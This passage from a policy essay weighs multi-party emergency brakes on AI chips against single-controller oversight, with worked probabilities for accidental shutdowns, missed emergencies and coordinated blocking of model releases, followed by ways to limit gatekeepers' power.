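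Supporters can reply that many overseers with limited, temporary powers are quite different from one controller. The bodies that run Buterin's emergency brake, for example, could stop everyone's industrial chips, but they couldn't single out a rival or keep their own chips running, and their approval would lapse every week. Because the brake couldn't be aimed at anyone, it would be much less useful to a would-be tyrant. The Commerce Department, by contrast, acted alone against one company in June.

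The number of overseers who must agree matters a lot. Suppose each of the three bodies has a 1% chance each week of accidentally failing to sign and a 30% chance of failing to act in a real emergency, and that all these failures are independent.

| Signatures needed to keep chips running | Chance of an accidental shutdown within a year | Chance that a real emergency goes unstopped |
|---|---|---|
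| All three | 79% | 3% |
| Any two | 1.5% | 22% |

Buterin's rule makes it easy to stop the chips, but it would cause frequent false alarms unless the bodies are very reliable. Either way, no single body could keep the chips running.

The reply is weaker for decisions about releasing models, because one permissive country can let a model's weights spread everywhere. If five countries each independently had an 80% chance of blocking a dangerous release, the chance of all five blocking it would be only 33%. To hold a capability back, the overseers would have to act together, and the more closely they coordinate, the more they resemble a single controller.

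They could still limit what they control by publishing their criteria, letting developers appeal, and setting expiry dates for restrictions. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. The company that sells the model would then at least no longer choose the defenders.

Expiry dates are the hardest of these limits to keep. If thousands of known flaws remain unfixed when a restriction is due to end, the gatekeeper will have a good reason to extend it. Paying people to fix the flaws would make it easier for the gatekeeper to let the restriction end.
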